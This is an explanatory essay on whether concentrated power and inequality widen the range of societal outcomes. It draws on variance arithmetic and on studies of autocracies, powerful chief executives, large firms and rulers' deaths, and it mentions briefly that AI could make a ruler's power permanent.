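# Does inequality widen the range of societal outcomes, and is concentrated power a source of catastrophic risk?

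## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

The claim that inequality widens the range of societal outcomes comes from economics and political science, and has also been part of the study of catastrophic risk since about 2020. When a few people make most of a society's decisions, its fortunes depend on them and may be very good or very bad, whereas societies with many decision-makers tend to have less extreme outcomes. Some writers also argue that concentrating power increases disasters faster than successes, that great private wealth helps bring about this kind of rule by the few, and that artificial intelligence (AI) could make its results permanent. If they are right, there is a reason to worry about inequality apart from fairness.

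In full, the argument has five steps:

1. Fewer deciders widen the spread of outcomes. One ruler's blunders and good ideas pass straight into policy, whereas the blunders and good ideas of many people partly cancel out.
2. The bad side widens more than the good side, because ruin comes more easily than success or is harder to undo.
3. Unequal wealth turns into unequal power. Money pays for lobbying, campaigns and newspapers, so a country with a few very large fortunes may end up with few real deciders as well.
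4. Inequality also weakens a society's capacity to absorb shocks. Where people distrust one another and public services are thin, the same flood or epidemic kills more of them.
5. AI could make concentration extreme and permanent. A ruler whose machines do the work of soldiers and officials needs fewer people's cooperation, and might never have to give up power.

Someone can accept some of the five claims without accepting them all. A person who doubts that money buys much political influence can still think dictatorship is dangerous, and unequal societies might cope badly with floods even if the rich have no more political influence than anyone else. But the argument that unequal wealth leads to unequal power, which in turn raises the chance of disaster, requires every link to hold. If three links are each 70% likely and independent of one another, the chance that all three hold is only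 about 34%.

### Income, wealth and power

Income is what people receive in a year, and wealth is what they own minus what they owe. A retired couple with a small pension and a paid-off house has a low income but a fair amount of wealth, while a newly qualified surgeon with large student debts has a high income but little wealth. Income inequality and wealth inequality are the uneven distribution of each, and wealth inequality is much larger. *Extreme Inequality as a Threat to Democracy* (2026), an editorial that draws on the World Inequality Report 2026, puts the combined income of the richest tenth of humanity at about seven times that of the poorer half, and the ratio for wealth at almost forty.

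Power is concentrated when a few people can decide matters for many and others cannot stop them. The chair of a residents' association who alone signs every contract for a block of flats has concentrated power over it, even if the chair owns the smallest flat in the building. The inability of others to stop decisions matters as much as the ability to make them. A prime minister decides a great deal, but parliament, the courts and the voters can all block those decisions. Power can also be concentrated when wealth is not. A communist party can keep wages fairly level while a dozen officials make every important decision.

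Writers on risk often don't separate economic inequality from concentrated power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, a single category covers both the concentration of "power and resources" through AI and the inequality that results. Because inequality is the result here, the category doesn't support the idea that wealth turns into power. In *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, Schmidt and Juijn (2023) use a narrower definition. They focus mostly on disposable income, meaning income after taxes and transfers, within rich countries, partly because most of the empirical research measures income. That is a sensible choice, but findings about income in rich countries don't carry over to billionaires' fortunes, or to dictators, without further argument.

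### Catastrophes and risk factors

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that causes very great harm worldwide. The term has no sharp boundary, but a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people across the world would clearly count, and a famine inside one country, however terrible, would not.

An existential catastrophe, which is worse and rarer, is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in this sense in 2002. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition that *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes alongside Bostrom's. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes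 a stable worldwide totalitarian regime that humanity never escapes among existential catastrophes.

A risk factor is a condition that makes catastrophes more likely without being one itself, as ice on a road makes crashes more likely. *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry that cites Ord, defines the term the same way for existential catastrophes and pairs it with "security factor", a condition that makes them less likely. In Schmidt and Juijn's account, the risk factors are conflict and carbon emissions, and income inequality may contribute to both.

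Concentrated power could be a risk factor for catastrophe, as when a ruler whom nobody can restrain gets into a nuclear war by mistake. It could also be the catastrophe itself, if the rule were worldwide, bad and permanent. Neither follows from concentration alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that, in the case of AI, anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It also warns that spreading powerful capabilities widely is not automatically safe, since somebody still has to monitor and govern them.

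### How a bad tail grows

This debate relies heavily on three statistical terms: variance, tails and skew. Suppose two bus routes both take thirty minutes on average, but one always takes between 28 and 32 minutes and the other takes anywhere from 15 to 45. The second has the higher variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in minutes rather than squared minutes. The tails are the rare extremes at either end, such as the one morning a year when the journey takes an hour and a half. Skew is lopsidedness. Real bus journeys are skewed because an empty road can save only so many minutes, while a breakdown can add any number.

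Suppose a whole society's possible outcomes lie on a single scale from bad to good, and a disaster is anything more than three standard deviations below the mean. If the outcomes follow a normal distribution (the symmetric bell curve), the chance of disaster is 0.13%, or about one in 740. With the disaster threshold fixed at that level, the chance can rise in three ways: the average can fall, the spread can widen, or the distribution can become more skewed towards the bad side.

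If the average falls by half a standard deviation, the disaster line is only 2.5 standard deviations below it, and the chance of disaster rises to 0.62%. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows by half, the line is two of the new standard deviations below the average, and the chance is 2.3%, about 17 times the original. A bell curve is symmetric, so skew requires a different distribution. One simple option is a reversed exponential distribution, in which outcomes can never be more than one standard deviation better than average but have a long tail on the bad side. With the original mean and standard deviation, the chance of disaster under this distribution is 1.8%.

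| Change to the distribution | Chance of disaster | Chance of an equally extreme success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Average lower by half a standard deviation | 0.62% | 0.02% |
| Spread half as large again | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Same average and spread, long tail on the bad side | 1.8% | none |

The rarer the disaster, the more the spread matters. If the line for disaster is set four standard deviations below the average, the same widening multiplies the chance of crossing it by about 120, while the same fall in the average multiplies it by about seven. This is why people who study extreme risks care about variance, which most economic debate leaves in the background. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because nobody has measured the fortunes of societies on a scale like this, and there is no particular reason to expect them to follow a bell curve.

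The last column of the table shows a gap in the argument. Widening a symmetric distribution makes ruinous dictators and brilliant ones more likely by the same amount, so a person who gave the two equal weight would not object to the gamble. More varied outcomes are more dangerous only if the distribution is skewed towards bad outcomes or a great loss matters more than a great gain of the same size, perhaps because the loss is irreversible.

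### Where the argument comes from

The economist Raaj Sah gave the first step its modern form in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991), an essay about human error. In a few pages on politics, Sah compared people with authority over society to investment managers who look after shares of a common fund. With fewer managers, the average return is the same but the results vary more. A centralised society might get a Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore through decades of rapid growth, or an Idi Amin, whose rule devastated Uganda. The equal averages apply only to the comparison with investment managers, and the essay expressly does not claim that real centralised and decentralised societies do equally well on average.

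Sah offered only a broad pattern as evidence. Most developing countries at the time had highly centralised governments, usually dictatorships, and all but a handful had done poorly. The exceptions included South Korea and Singapore, which admirers of strong government liked to cite. Sah took this to fit the theory, but it fits only loosely, because the same pattern would appear if dictatorship lowered the average outcome and left a long tail on the good side. The pattern does not by itself show that the bad tail is longer.

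In the Econlib blog post *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, a lecturer describes often telling students that dictatorships and democracies grow equally fast on average but that dictatorships vary more, and then looking for a source. The search led to an essay by Sah, which had no statistics, and through it to Almeida and Ferreira (2002). Their paper, *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, tested the conjecture on growth rates and found that it held. The post reports that the variance of growth is 4.5 times as large in dictatorships, which makes the standard deviation a little more than twice as large.

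Other economists and political scientists have since found similar results. Knutsen (2018) reviewed them in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* and added data on 184 countries, with some series going back to 1789. According to that review, researchers still disagree about whether democracy raises average growth, but the finding that autocracies vary more is much more consistent. More recently, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, studied growth under different kinds of autocracy, including personalist regimes, in which one person or a small circle rules without a party, legislature or army able to check them.

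Philosophers took up the subject in the 2020s, mostly from the standpoint of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral priorities. Schmidt and Juijn argued that income inequality in rich countries probably raises existential risk, but called this part of their case speculative. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) discussed lock-in, a state in which rulers, values or institutions cannot be dislodged for a very long time. One of their examples is a dictator who stays in power with the help of AI surveillance and life-extending drugs or treatments.

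The subject has changed over thirty-odd years. Sah wrote about political authority, the growth researchers compare democracies with autocracies, and Schmidt and Juijn write mainly about household incomes. They can all seem to be defending one thesis about "inequality", and evidence for one claim can seem to support the others.

### Spread across countries, over time, and in humanity's single future

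"A wider range of outcomes" can also mean more variation across countries or more variation within each country over time. If one country grows by 6% every year and another doesn't grow at all, the spread across countries is wide, but neither country's growth varies over time. If both alternate between a year of 6% growth and a year of none, each country's growth varies from year to year, but over any two years they grow by the same amount. Almeida and Ferreira found more variation of both kinds among centralised societies. They could have found one without the other, because a durable dictatorship with a steady policy, good or bad, adds to the differences between countries but hardly at all to the variation within its own.

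Arguments about existential catastrophe use "spread" in a third sense, to mean the range of futures that a well-informed person today should think possible. Humanity has only one future, so there is no set of cases to compare. Forethought gives the example of a dictator who rules the world under a regime that never ends. The resulting society might be anything from "maximally bad" to "maximally good", depending on what the dictator happened to want. In one model in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, adding powerholders (people with a real share in the decisions that shape the future) beyond a certain number narrows this range without changing the expected value.

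The growth statistics are some evidence about this last kind of spread, since the suspected cause, too few people making decisions, is the same. But they are limited evidence, because countries today can get help from one another, and a world under one ruler would have no other countries to turn to. When a dictator wrecks a country, its neighbours go on trading, send food and take in refugees, and a later government can copy whatever worked next door. A hundred separate dictatorships could therefore each face a very wide range of outcomes while the fortunes of humanity as a whole barely moved. Humanity as a whole would face that range only if a few people came to decide for everyone, or if one ruler's mistake reached far beyond the border, as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would.

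## How spreading decisions over many people narrows the range of outcomes

Suppose a town must decide how much grain to store against a bad harvest, and each person's estimate of the right amount is equally likely to be ten tonnes too high or ten tonnes too low. If the mayor decides alone, the town always stores ten tonnes too much or too little. If two councillors make independent estimates and the town stores the average, their errors cancel half the time, and the town misses by ten tonnes only when both err in the same direction. The average error is zero either way, but averaging the two estimates halves the variance, which reduces the standard deviation from 10 tonnes to about 7.

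To make this general, give everyone a share of influence, with the shares adding up to 1, and let the outcome be the sum of all the judgements, each multiplied by its owner's share. Multiplying a quantity by a share w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent quantities add up. So if everyone's judgement has the same variance,

variance of the outcome = individual variance × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

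The sum in brackets is the concentration index, which economists also call the Herfindahl index. It is 1 when one person holds all the power and 1/n when n people share it equally. The same arithmetic holds when people differ in their wants rather than their beliefs.

If one person deciding alone would produce outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, a hundred equal deciders have an index of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If one person instead holds half the influence and the other 99 share the rest equally, that person adds 0.25 to the index and the others together add only 0.0025. The standard deviation then rises to 0.50, about the same as with four equal deciders.

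### Shared errors

The councillors may not err independently. If they all consult the same almanac and the almanac is wrong, they will all store too little. Each judgement then has a part that everyone shares and a private part, and averaging shrinks only the private part. Write r for the correlation between any two people's judgements, which is also the fraction of the variance that they share. The formula becomes

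variance of the outcome = individual variance × [r + (1 − r) × concentration index]

The table compares independent judgements with judgements correlated at 0.3. A disaster here is an outcome more than two individual standard deviations below the average, and the chances are based on a bell curve.

| Who decides | Index | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, r = 0.3 | Chance of disaster, independent | Chance of disaster, r = 0.3 |
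|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equals | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.55 | practically none | 1 in 6,500 |
| One with half, 99 sharing the rest | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 530 |
| A sole ruler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 44 |

Shared errors limit how much adding people narrows the range of outcomes. If the correlation between deciders' errors (r) is 0.3, ten equal deciders give a standard deviation of 0.61, and either a hundred or a million give about 0.55. Most of the benefit comes from the first handful of people, so a parliament of six hundred is hardly steadier than a cabinet of twenty. Even so, disaster is about 150 times rarer with a hundred equal deciders than with a sole ruler, because the chance of a rare event depends strongly on the spread.

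Nobody has measured r for a whole society, and 0.3 is only an illustration. The value of r can also change. Someone who bought most of a country's newspapers could raise it without taking away anyone's vote, if readers came to share the same mistakes.

### Majority votes

The averaging formula suits budgets and other matters on which people compromise. Under majority rule, however, anyone with more than half the votes decides everything. When one person has 51% of the influence, the formula puts the standard deviation of outcomes at about 0.51, but if that influence takes the form of votes, the true figure is 1, the same as under a sole ruler.

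A person can have a lot of power without holding a majority of the votes. Suppose one person has 50 of 101 votes, 51 others have one each, and they are setting a tax rate. If members can put any rate to a vote against any other, the large holder gets exactly the rate she wants unless all 51 others want a higher one or all 51 want a lower one. If her preferred rate is drawn from the same distribution as theirs, that happens 2 times in 52, or about 4% of the time, and the vote then settles on the preferred rate of whoever is closest to her. The spread of outcomes is therefore nearly as wide as it would be under a sole ruler. If she held one more of the 101 votes, she would also get her way in the remaining 4% of cases.

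### Vetoes and go-aheads

Many public decisions, such as whether to build a dam, are yes or no. The people deciding can err by accepting a bad project or by rejecting a good one. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz studied how the arrangement of decision-makers affects these errors. They compared a hierarchy, in which two people must approve a project one after the other, with a polyarchy, in which either person can approve it alone.

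Suppose each person independently approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The last two columns of the table show the expected value of considering one good project and one bad one, counting the gain from a good project as 1.

| Arrangement | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Value if a bad project costs 1 | Value if a bad project costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | −1.20 |
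| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 4% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 36% | 0.60 | −2.64 |

With equal stakes, the three arrangements happen to be equally good. When mistakes are very harmful, only the hierarchy is worth having. Adding deciders can therefore increase or reduce safety. A reckless war is less likely if ten ministers must all sign the order, but more likely if any one of ten generals can start it. Any other harm that a single actor can cause also becomes more likely as more people gain the power to cause it.

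Polyarchy does better with unfamiliar ideas, which most people tend to turn down. Sah gives the example of photocopying. Almost all the major office equipment companies failed to see an attractive market in it, but Xerox went ahead. If one company had run the whole industry, photocopiers might have arrived much later.

A committee can choose a point between the two extremes by setting the number of votes it requires. Suppose that half of all projects are good and that each of eleven members again approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. Each yes vote then multiplies the odds that a project is good by four, and each no vote divides them by four. If a bad project loses as much as a good one earns, the best rule is a simple majority of six. Sah derives this as a general result for cases like this one. If a bad project loses a hundred times as much as a good one earns, the best rule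 is eight votes out of eleven. The committee then accepts about one bad project in 4,000, compared with one in 86 under simple majority, but it also rejects 16% of good projects instead of about 1%.

### Centralised societies

Sah's argument about countries expresses the averaging formula in words. Sah compares people in authority to investment managers, and also answers two old arguments for central control.

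One argument for centralisation is that a single authority can coordinate everything and exploit economies of scale, as Soviet planners hoped to do when they collectivised agriculture. Sah replies that coordination requires communication, which is slow and often garbled, so beyond some point more coordination does harm. One bad dictator can also do damage in a few years that outlasts any gains from scale if the economy performs much worse once its capital falls below some threshold, as when a country loses its credit rating and can borrow only at very high interest rates.

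The other argument is that a society with few powerful posts can fill them very carefully. Imperial China chose its officials by elaborate examinations for about two thousand years, and Britain took similar care in recruiting its small colonial civil services. Sah objects that candidates learn to pass the test through coaching, and that the qualities a society needs change faster than its tests do. A larger group is more likely to include somebody with the qualities that turn out to matter.

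Careful selection lowers the individual variance in the formula, which can make up for a high concentration index. To be as steady as a hundred equals who judge independently, a sole ruler would need a standard deviation one tenth as large as each of theirs, which is hardly plausible. If the equals' errors were correlated, with r at 0.3, the ruler's standard deviation would need to be only 45% smaller. The case for a well-chosen elite is therefore much stronger if ordinary people tend to make the same mistakes.

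Sah describes a result from joint work with Stiglitz on organisations in which managers appoint their successors. The quality of management varies more when a few managers make most of the appointments, because each manager's judgement of people, good or bad, affects many posts.

### Very large firms

The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) calculates that if a typical firm's productivity growth has a standard deviation of 12% a year, a million equal and independent firms would give the economy a standard deviation of 12% divided by 1,000, or 0.012%. This averaging is why economists used to assume that the luck of individual companies could not move national output, which in practice fluctuates by around 1%.

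But firms are very unequal in size. The square root of the concentration index for American firms' sales was 5.3% in 2008, which gives a standard deviation of 0.63% before counting any knock-on effects. About 360 firms of equal size would produce the same standard deviation, although the country has millions of firms.

Adding more firms barely narrows the spread, because firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which firms ten times as large are about a tenth as common. The largest few firms therefore account for a sizeable part of the total, however many firms a country has. If firms were equal in size, the spread would shrink with the square root of their number, so going from ten thousand firms to a million would cut it by a factor of ten. Under Zipf's law, the spread shrinks with the logarithm of the number, so the same increase cuts it by only a third.

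Gabaix tested the idea on the hundred largest American firms. He subtracted an average growth rate from each firm's growth to isolate the firm's own luck, then weighted the result by its sales. These firm-specific movements explained about a third of the variation in the growth of national output. Smaller countries can depend on a single company. In 2000, Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth. Supply links can have a similar effect. According to *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, shocks to single industries cause sizeable swings in the whole economy only if some industries are much more important as suppliers than others.

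This is good evidence that inequality of size keeps shocks from averaging out, but the inequality is between firms. The shocks also include events like a strike at a giant carmaker, which need not result from a bad decision. Gabaix suggests extending the analysis to business groups and cites estimates that the ten richest families control assets equal to 84% of a year's output in Hong Kong and 39% in Thailand. These estimates don't show whether output varies more where families control more.

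### Powerful chief executives

Companies offer a more direct test, because there are many of them and their results are easy to measure. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) studied 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. They counted chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only company executive on the board, or also held the other top titles, usually chairman and president. They removed the part of each company's monthly share return that followed the market, then tested whether the remainder was larger, in either direction, under powerful chief executives.

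The spread of returns was 18.5% larger when a founder was in charge and 4.6% larger when the chief executive was the only insider on the board. Holding several titles or having a say in who joined the board made no clear difference. The fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives included both the best and the worst performers, and companies with more powerful chief executives did not perform worse on average. In industries where managers have little discretion, such as petroleum, the chief executive's power made virtually no difference to the spread of returns, as one would expect if power affects returns through the decisions chief executives make.

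An 18.5% increase in spread is much smaller than the tenfold difference in the example of a hundred independent equals. But if outcomes followed a bell curve, and a disaster were any outcome below a threshold set at three standard deviations under the average before the increase, the wider spread would make disasters about four times as likely.

Companies might also give their chief executives more power after a triumph or a crisis, which would produce the same correlation. Adams and colleagues checked the order of events and found that extreme returns tended to follow a chief executive's becoming the only insider on the board, but did not predict it. They also tried to isolate differences in control unrelated to current performance by comparing companies according to how many founders they had had and whether any had died, since a dead founder cannot run a company. The estimated effect of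 founder control on the standard deviation of monthly returns then rose from 0.021 to 0.089. This larger estimate is hard to believe, because the average standard deviation was only 0.094 and having a founder in charge would almost double it. More likely, companies with living founders differ in ways that the study could not fully control for.

*Board size and the variability of corporate performance* (Cheng, 2008) found that share returns and profits varied less at companies with larger boards. These companies also spent less on research and made fewer acquisitions, so some of their steadiness may come from attempting less, as in a hierarchy with many vetoes, rather than from averaging out errors. Volatility could also lead companies to choose smaller boards. *The determinants of board structure* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2008), a study of nearly 7,000 firms, found that companies with volatile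 returns tend to have smaller boards.

More recent work on takeovers found the opposite of what the averaging argument predicts. In *CEO Power and Dispersion of Acquirer Returns*, Gong, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 3,180 takeover bids that American companies announced between 1996 and 2023, and how investors reacted to each. When the chief executive scored one standard deviation higher on an index of power, positive reactions were on average 5.7% smaller and negative ones 5.1% smaller. Gong and colleagues think this is because chief executives who are free to choose avoid risky deals, since a failed takeover is conspicuous and can get them fired.

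Part of the disagreement is about what counts as power. In the takeover study's index, a large board and a low proportion of independent directors are both signs of a powerful chief executive. Adams and colleagues regarded other executives on the board as people who share in the decisions, and in Cheng's data companies with large boards had steadier results. A company with a large board full of its own executives might count as one-person rule in the takeover study and as shared rule in the study by Adams and colleagues. The career explanation also requires that somebody can still dismiss the chief executive, so a dictator whom nobody can remove has less reason to avoid risk.

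Chief executives may not matter much to most companies. Board Agenda (2021) reports a study by Bris and Zargari in which chief executives explained only about 2% of the variability in share returns. The founder result also implies a small effect across the whole sample. A spread 18.5% wider means about 40% more variance, but founders ran the company in only 9% of the yearly observations, so the extra variance overall comes to less than 4%. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but they are compatible with a few bosses mattering a great deal and most mattering little.

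### Herding, polarisation and wealth without votes

The averaging formula assumes that people form their judgements separately. Suppose the eleven committee members instead vote in turn, each hearing the earlier votes. If the first two vote yes, the odds that yes is right are sixteen to one. A third member who privately leans towards no still faces odds of four to one in favour of yes, and sensibly votes yes. Everyone after that does the same, so their votes add no information. If the first two disagree, the next two are in the same position as the first two were. The committee therefore goes wrong whenever the first pair to agree is wrong, which happens about 6% of the time, compared with about 1% if the same people voted separately. Adding members would reduce the error further if they voted separately, but hardly at all if they followed one another. Sah makes the general point that people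 who communicate can contaminate one another's information.

Discussion also tends to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned, making the decision more extreme than the average of their original views. This is called group polarisation. Adams and colleagues mention experiments in which groups made riskier choices, and others in which the group's judgement matched the average of its members' earlier judgements. They add that "risk" in this research does not mean quite the same as variability in results. Polarisation would have to be strong to cancel the benefit of having many deciders. If r is 0.3, discussion would need to multiply the group's average leaning by 1.8 before a hundred equal deciders varied as much as a sole ruler.

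The formula's weights are shares of influence, so it also doesn't count wealth that carries no decision rights. Someone who inherits a tenth of a country's shares through funds whose managers cast all the votes is very rich but has no say in how the companies are run. A founder with special voting shares may own only a twentieth of a company and control it completely. Adams and colleagues found that founder control was associated with more volatile returns, even when they held the chief executive's shareholding constant. Larger shareholdings were also associated with more volatility, up to a point, but they usually carry more votes. Through this mechanism, greater wealth inequality widens a society's range of outcomes only to the extent that the rich gain a larger share in its decisions.

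## Economic growth under rulers with few checks

Data on companies can show whether powerful individuals produce more varied results, but the argument about inequality concerns whole societies. Economists have mostly tested it using economic growth, because they have growth estimates for nearly every country, some going back two centuries. Growth is a narrow measure that doesn't count deaths from famine or war. The studies also examine only concentrated power, not unequal incomes or wealth.

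### The spread of growth rates

Knutsen calculated how fast income per person grew in each country in each decade since 1790. A country counted as a democracy if, at the start of the decade, it held reasonably free and fair multiparty elections and scored above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy.

| Average yearly growth over a decade | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0% | 2.4% |
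| Standard deviation | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Worst tenth of decades: growth below | −1.6% | 0.1% |
| Worst twentieth of decades: growth below | −2.7% | −0.5% |

In one of every twenty decades under autocratic rule, the economy shrank by an average of at least 2.7% a year, enough to lose about a quarter of its size in ten years.

Bad decades could be worse under autocracy because growth is lower on average, because it varies more, or both. At the cutoff for the worst twentieth of decades, growth is 2.2 points lower in autocracies than in democracies. The lower average accounts for 1.4 points of that gap and the wider spread for 0.8. At the cutoff for the worst tenth, the gap is 1.7 points, and the wider spread accounts for only 0.3. Moderately bad decades therefore fall about equally far below each system's average, and the difference in spread shows mainly in rarer extremes. Knutsen's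 examples of extreme failure are China during the Great Leap Forward (Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialisation), Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The gap in averages may partly reflect timing, since there were few democracies in the nineteenth century, when most economies grew slowly.

The pattern also appears over the half century from 1950 to 2000. Growth in the more autocratic countries ranged from about −2% a year in the Democratic Republic of Congo to almost 6% in Taiwan, while in the more democratic ones it ranged from about 0.5% in Venezuela to 5% in Botswana. Many autocracies therefore ended the period poorer than they began, but none of the more democratic countries did. Standard deviations are a better guide than these ranges, because a range depends on a single country at each end and tends to be wider in a larger group.

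Autocracies could also vary more because they tend to exist in turbulent times and places. Knutsen ran regressions that adjust for a country's income, for events that affected all countries in a given year, and for each country's permanent characteristics. The last adjustment in effect compares each country with itself at more and less democratic times. Autocracy raised by about 5 percentage points the chance that the economy would be shrinking five years later, compared with an overall chance of 34%. Moving from the top of the democracy index to the bottom raised it by 13 points.

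The results for volatility, which Knutsen measured as the variation in each country's yearly growth over the following ten years, are weaker. Growth was clearly steadier in democracies when he compared different countries. When he compared each country with itself over time, using a simple division into democracies and autocracies, the estimated difference halved and was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. With the finer index, the estimate shrank by only about a sixth and stayed significant. Some of the extra volatility of autocracies therefore probably comes from lasting features of countries that tend to be autocratic, such as geography or dependence on a single export.

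### Personal rule and party rule

If democracies are steadier because their decisions average the views of many people, autocrats who need a party committee's agreement (institutionalised autocracies) should produce steadier results than those who decide alone (personalist regimes). Blattman and colleagues compared both kinds of autocracy with democracies, using yearly growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. Average growth was 2.4% in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist regimes. A country that grows one percentage point faster for fifty years ends up 64% richer than it otherwise would.

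On these figures, autocracies with internal checks grow faster on average than those without, but their growth still varies far more than that of democracies. This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the averaging argument. One possible explanation is that members of a ruling party often share the same mistakes or dare not point them out, so a committee of twenty may avoid few more mistakes than one person would. Blattman and colleagues did not test this explanation, since their regressions concern average growth and not its spread.

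Those regressions try to separate the effect of the political system from everything else that affects income. In outline, the model is

log income = a × autocracy + p × personalist autocracy + effects of income in the previous four years + country effect + year effect + chance

The number a is the difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, and p is the additional difference under personal rule. The estimates adjust for the previous four years because coups often follow recessions. Without that adjustment, the recession that brought a dictator to power would be counted as an effect of his rule.

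Interpreting a and p as causal effects requires assuming sequential exogeneity. This means that the remaining shocks to income are unrelated to the country's present and past political systems, once the model has accounted for past income, the country and the year. The assumption would fail if, for example, generals handed power to a strongman because they foresaw a crisis that had not yet affected the income figures.

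The estimate of a was never distinguishable from zero. The estimate of p depended heavily on which of six measures of personal rule Blattman and colleagues used.

| Measure of personal rule | What it is based on | Income compared with institutionalised autocracies, first year | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation | Offices the ruler holds, relatives in office, freedom from party and army | −1.0% | Yes |
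| Veto players | Branches of government that can block a change of policy | −0.9% | Yes |
| Regime category | Scholars' classification of the whole regime | −0.6% | No |
| Latent personalism | The ruler's ties to the security forces, party and army | +0.1% | No |
| Executive constraints | Institutional limits on the chief executive | +0.1% | No |
| Presidentialism | Whether courts, legislature and watchdogs can check the executive | +0.2% | No |

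Only two of the six measures of personalist rule show a clear growth penalty, although the regime category usually shows one too when Blattman and colleagues use other income data. The results differ partly because the measures barely agree on which regimes are personalist. Most of the correlations between them are around 0.2, and some count Mao's China as personalist while others do not. The result for power consolidation is the most convincing, because that measure was designed to capture what the theory describes, and the result holds after removing any single country or extreme growth episodes. Personalist rule also differs from repressive rule. The Soviet Union after Stalin was repressive but fairly institutionalised, whereas Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has kept competitive elections while power has become highly concentrated.

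Knutsen's data, which cover a longer period, show part of the same pattern. Single-party autocracies grew about one percentage point a year faster than personalist ones, and autocracies with well-organised parties grew faster than those with weak parties. But autocracies in which the legislature could question and investigate the ruler did not grow faster, and may have grown slightly more slowly. Parties may therefore help for reasons other than their power to stop bad decisions. For example, a party that expects to outlive its leader has reason to care about the economy twenty years ahead.

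Blattman and colleagues looked for mechanisms, and their results also point to incentives. Private investment was lower and riots were more common under personal rule as measured by power consolidation. When the measure was veto players instead, fewer children were in school and more children died. A factory owner who fears confiscation will invest less even if the ruler makes no mistakes. This lowers average growth without necessarily widening its spread.

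### What happens when a ruler dies

None of this shows that rulers themselves produce the extremes. Comparing growth before and after a change of leader is not enough, because voters and plotters tend to remove leaders when the economy is doing badly. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2004) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. It finds 57 usable cases among more than a thousand leaders since 1945. It excludes assassinations because they may be a response to a country's troubles.

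Growth changed by more than chance would explain after autocrats died, for better or worse, but not after democratic leaders died. The averaging argument predicts this difference, because a democratic leader's personal judgement carries less weight.

In Mozambique, income fell by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all land. During his rule, most Portuguese settlers left and a guerrilla war began. After he died in 1986, his successor turned to free markets and sought peace, and growth averaged 2.4%. In Ivory Coast, Félix Houphouët-Boigny borrowed heavily in the 1980s and built the world's largest Catholic church in his home town, but cocoa and coffee prices also collapsed, so it is hard to say how much of the economic decline he caused. In Taiwan, growth hardly changed after Chiang Kai-shek's son succeeded him.

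In this early version of their work, Jones and Olken also found that growth tended to improve after autocrats died, by as much as three percentage points a year after the deaths of the most autocratic. This does not show that the typical autocrat is worse than the typical successor, because rulers who cling to power until death may be worse than most, or worse than they were when younger. Leaders who died in office were eight years older than other leaders. The deaths of autocrats also tended to lead to more democracy, so some of the change in growth may come from a change of system rather than of leader.

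*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studied 339 monarchs in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. It measures their ability using the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century scholar who graded monarchs' intelligence from historical accounts. Historians may have thought a king clever because his kingdom prospered. To get around this problem, the study uses inbreeding, which lowered the ability of many royal heirs and which nobody at the time knew to be harmful. Carlos II of Spain was the child of an uncle and niece, but generations of earlier marriages between relatives had made him as inbred as the child of a brother and sister.

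If inbreeding affected states only through the quality of their rulers, it works somewhat like a random assignment of good and bad kings. A ruler one standard deviation more able expanded the state's territory by about 16% and its urban population by about 14%. The results held when Ottinger and Voigtländer used only the inbreeding inherited from earlier generations, which the parents' choice of each other could not explain. This check addresses the concern that dynasties might have married their relatives more often when their states were already in trouble, which would undermine the comparison.

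Where parliaments or other bodies substantially limited a monarch's power, the monarch's ability made almost no difference to territory or urban population. This is the most direct evidence that checks remove the effect of a ruler's personal qualities. However, states that developed strong parliaments may have differed in other ways that explain the result. Territory is also an odd measure of success, since what one king gained another usually lost.

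### Good and bad years under the same ruler

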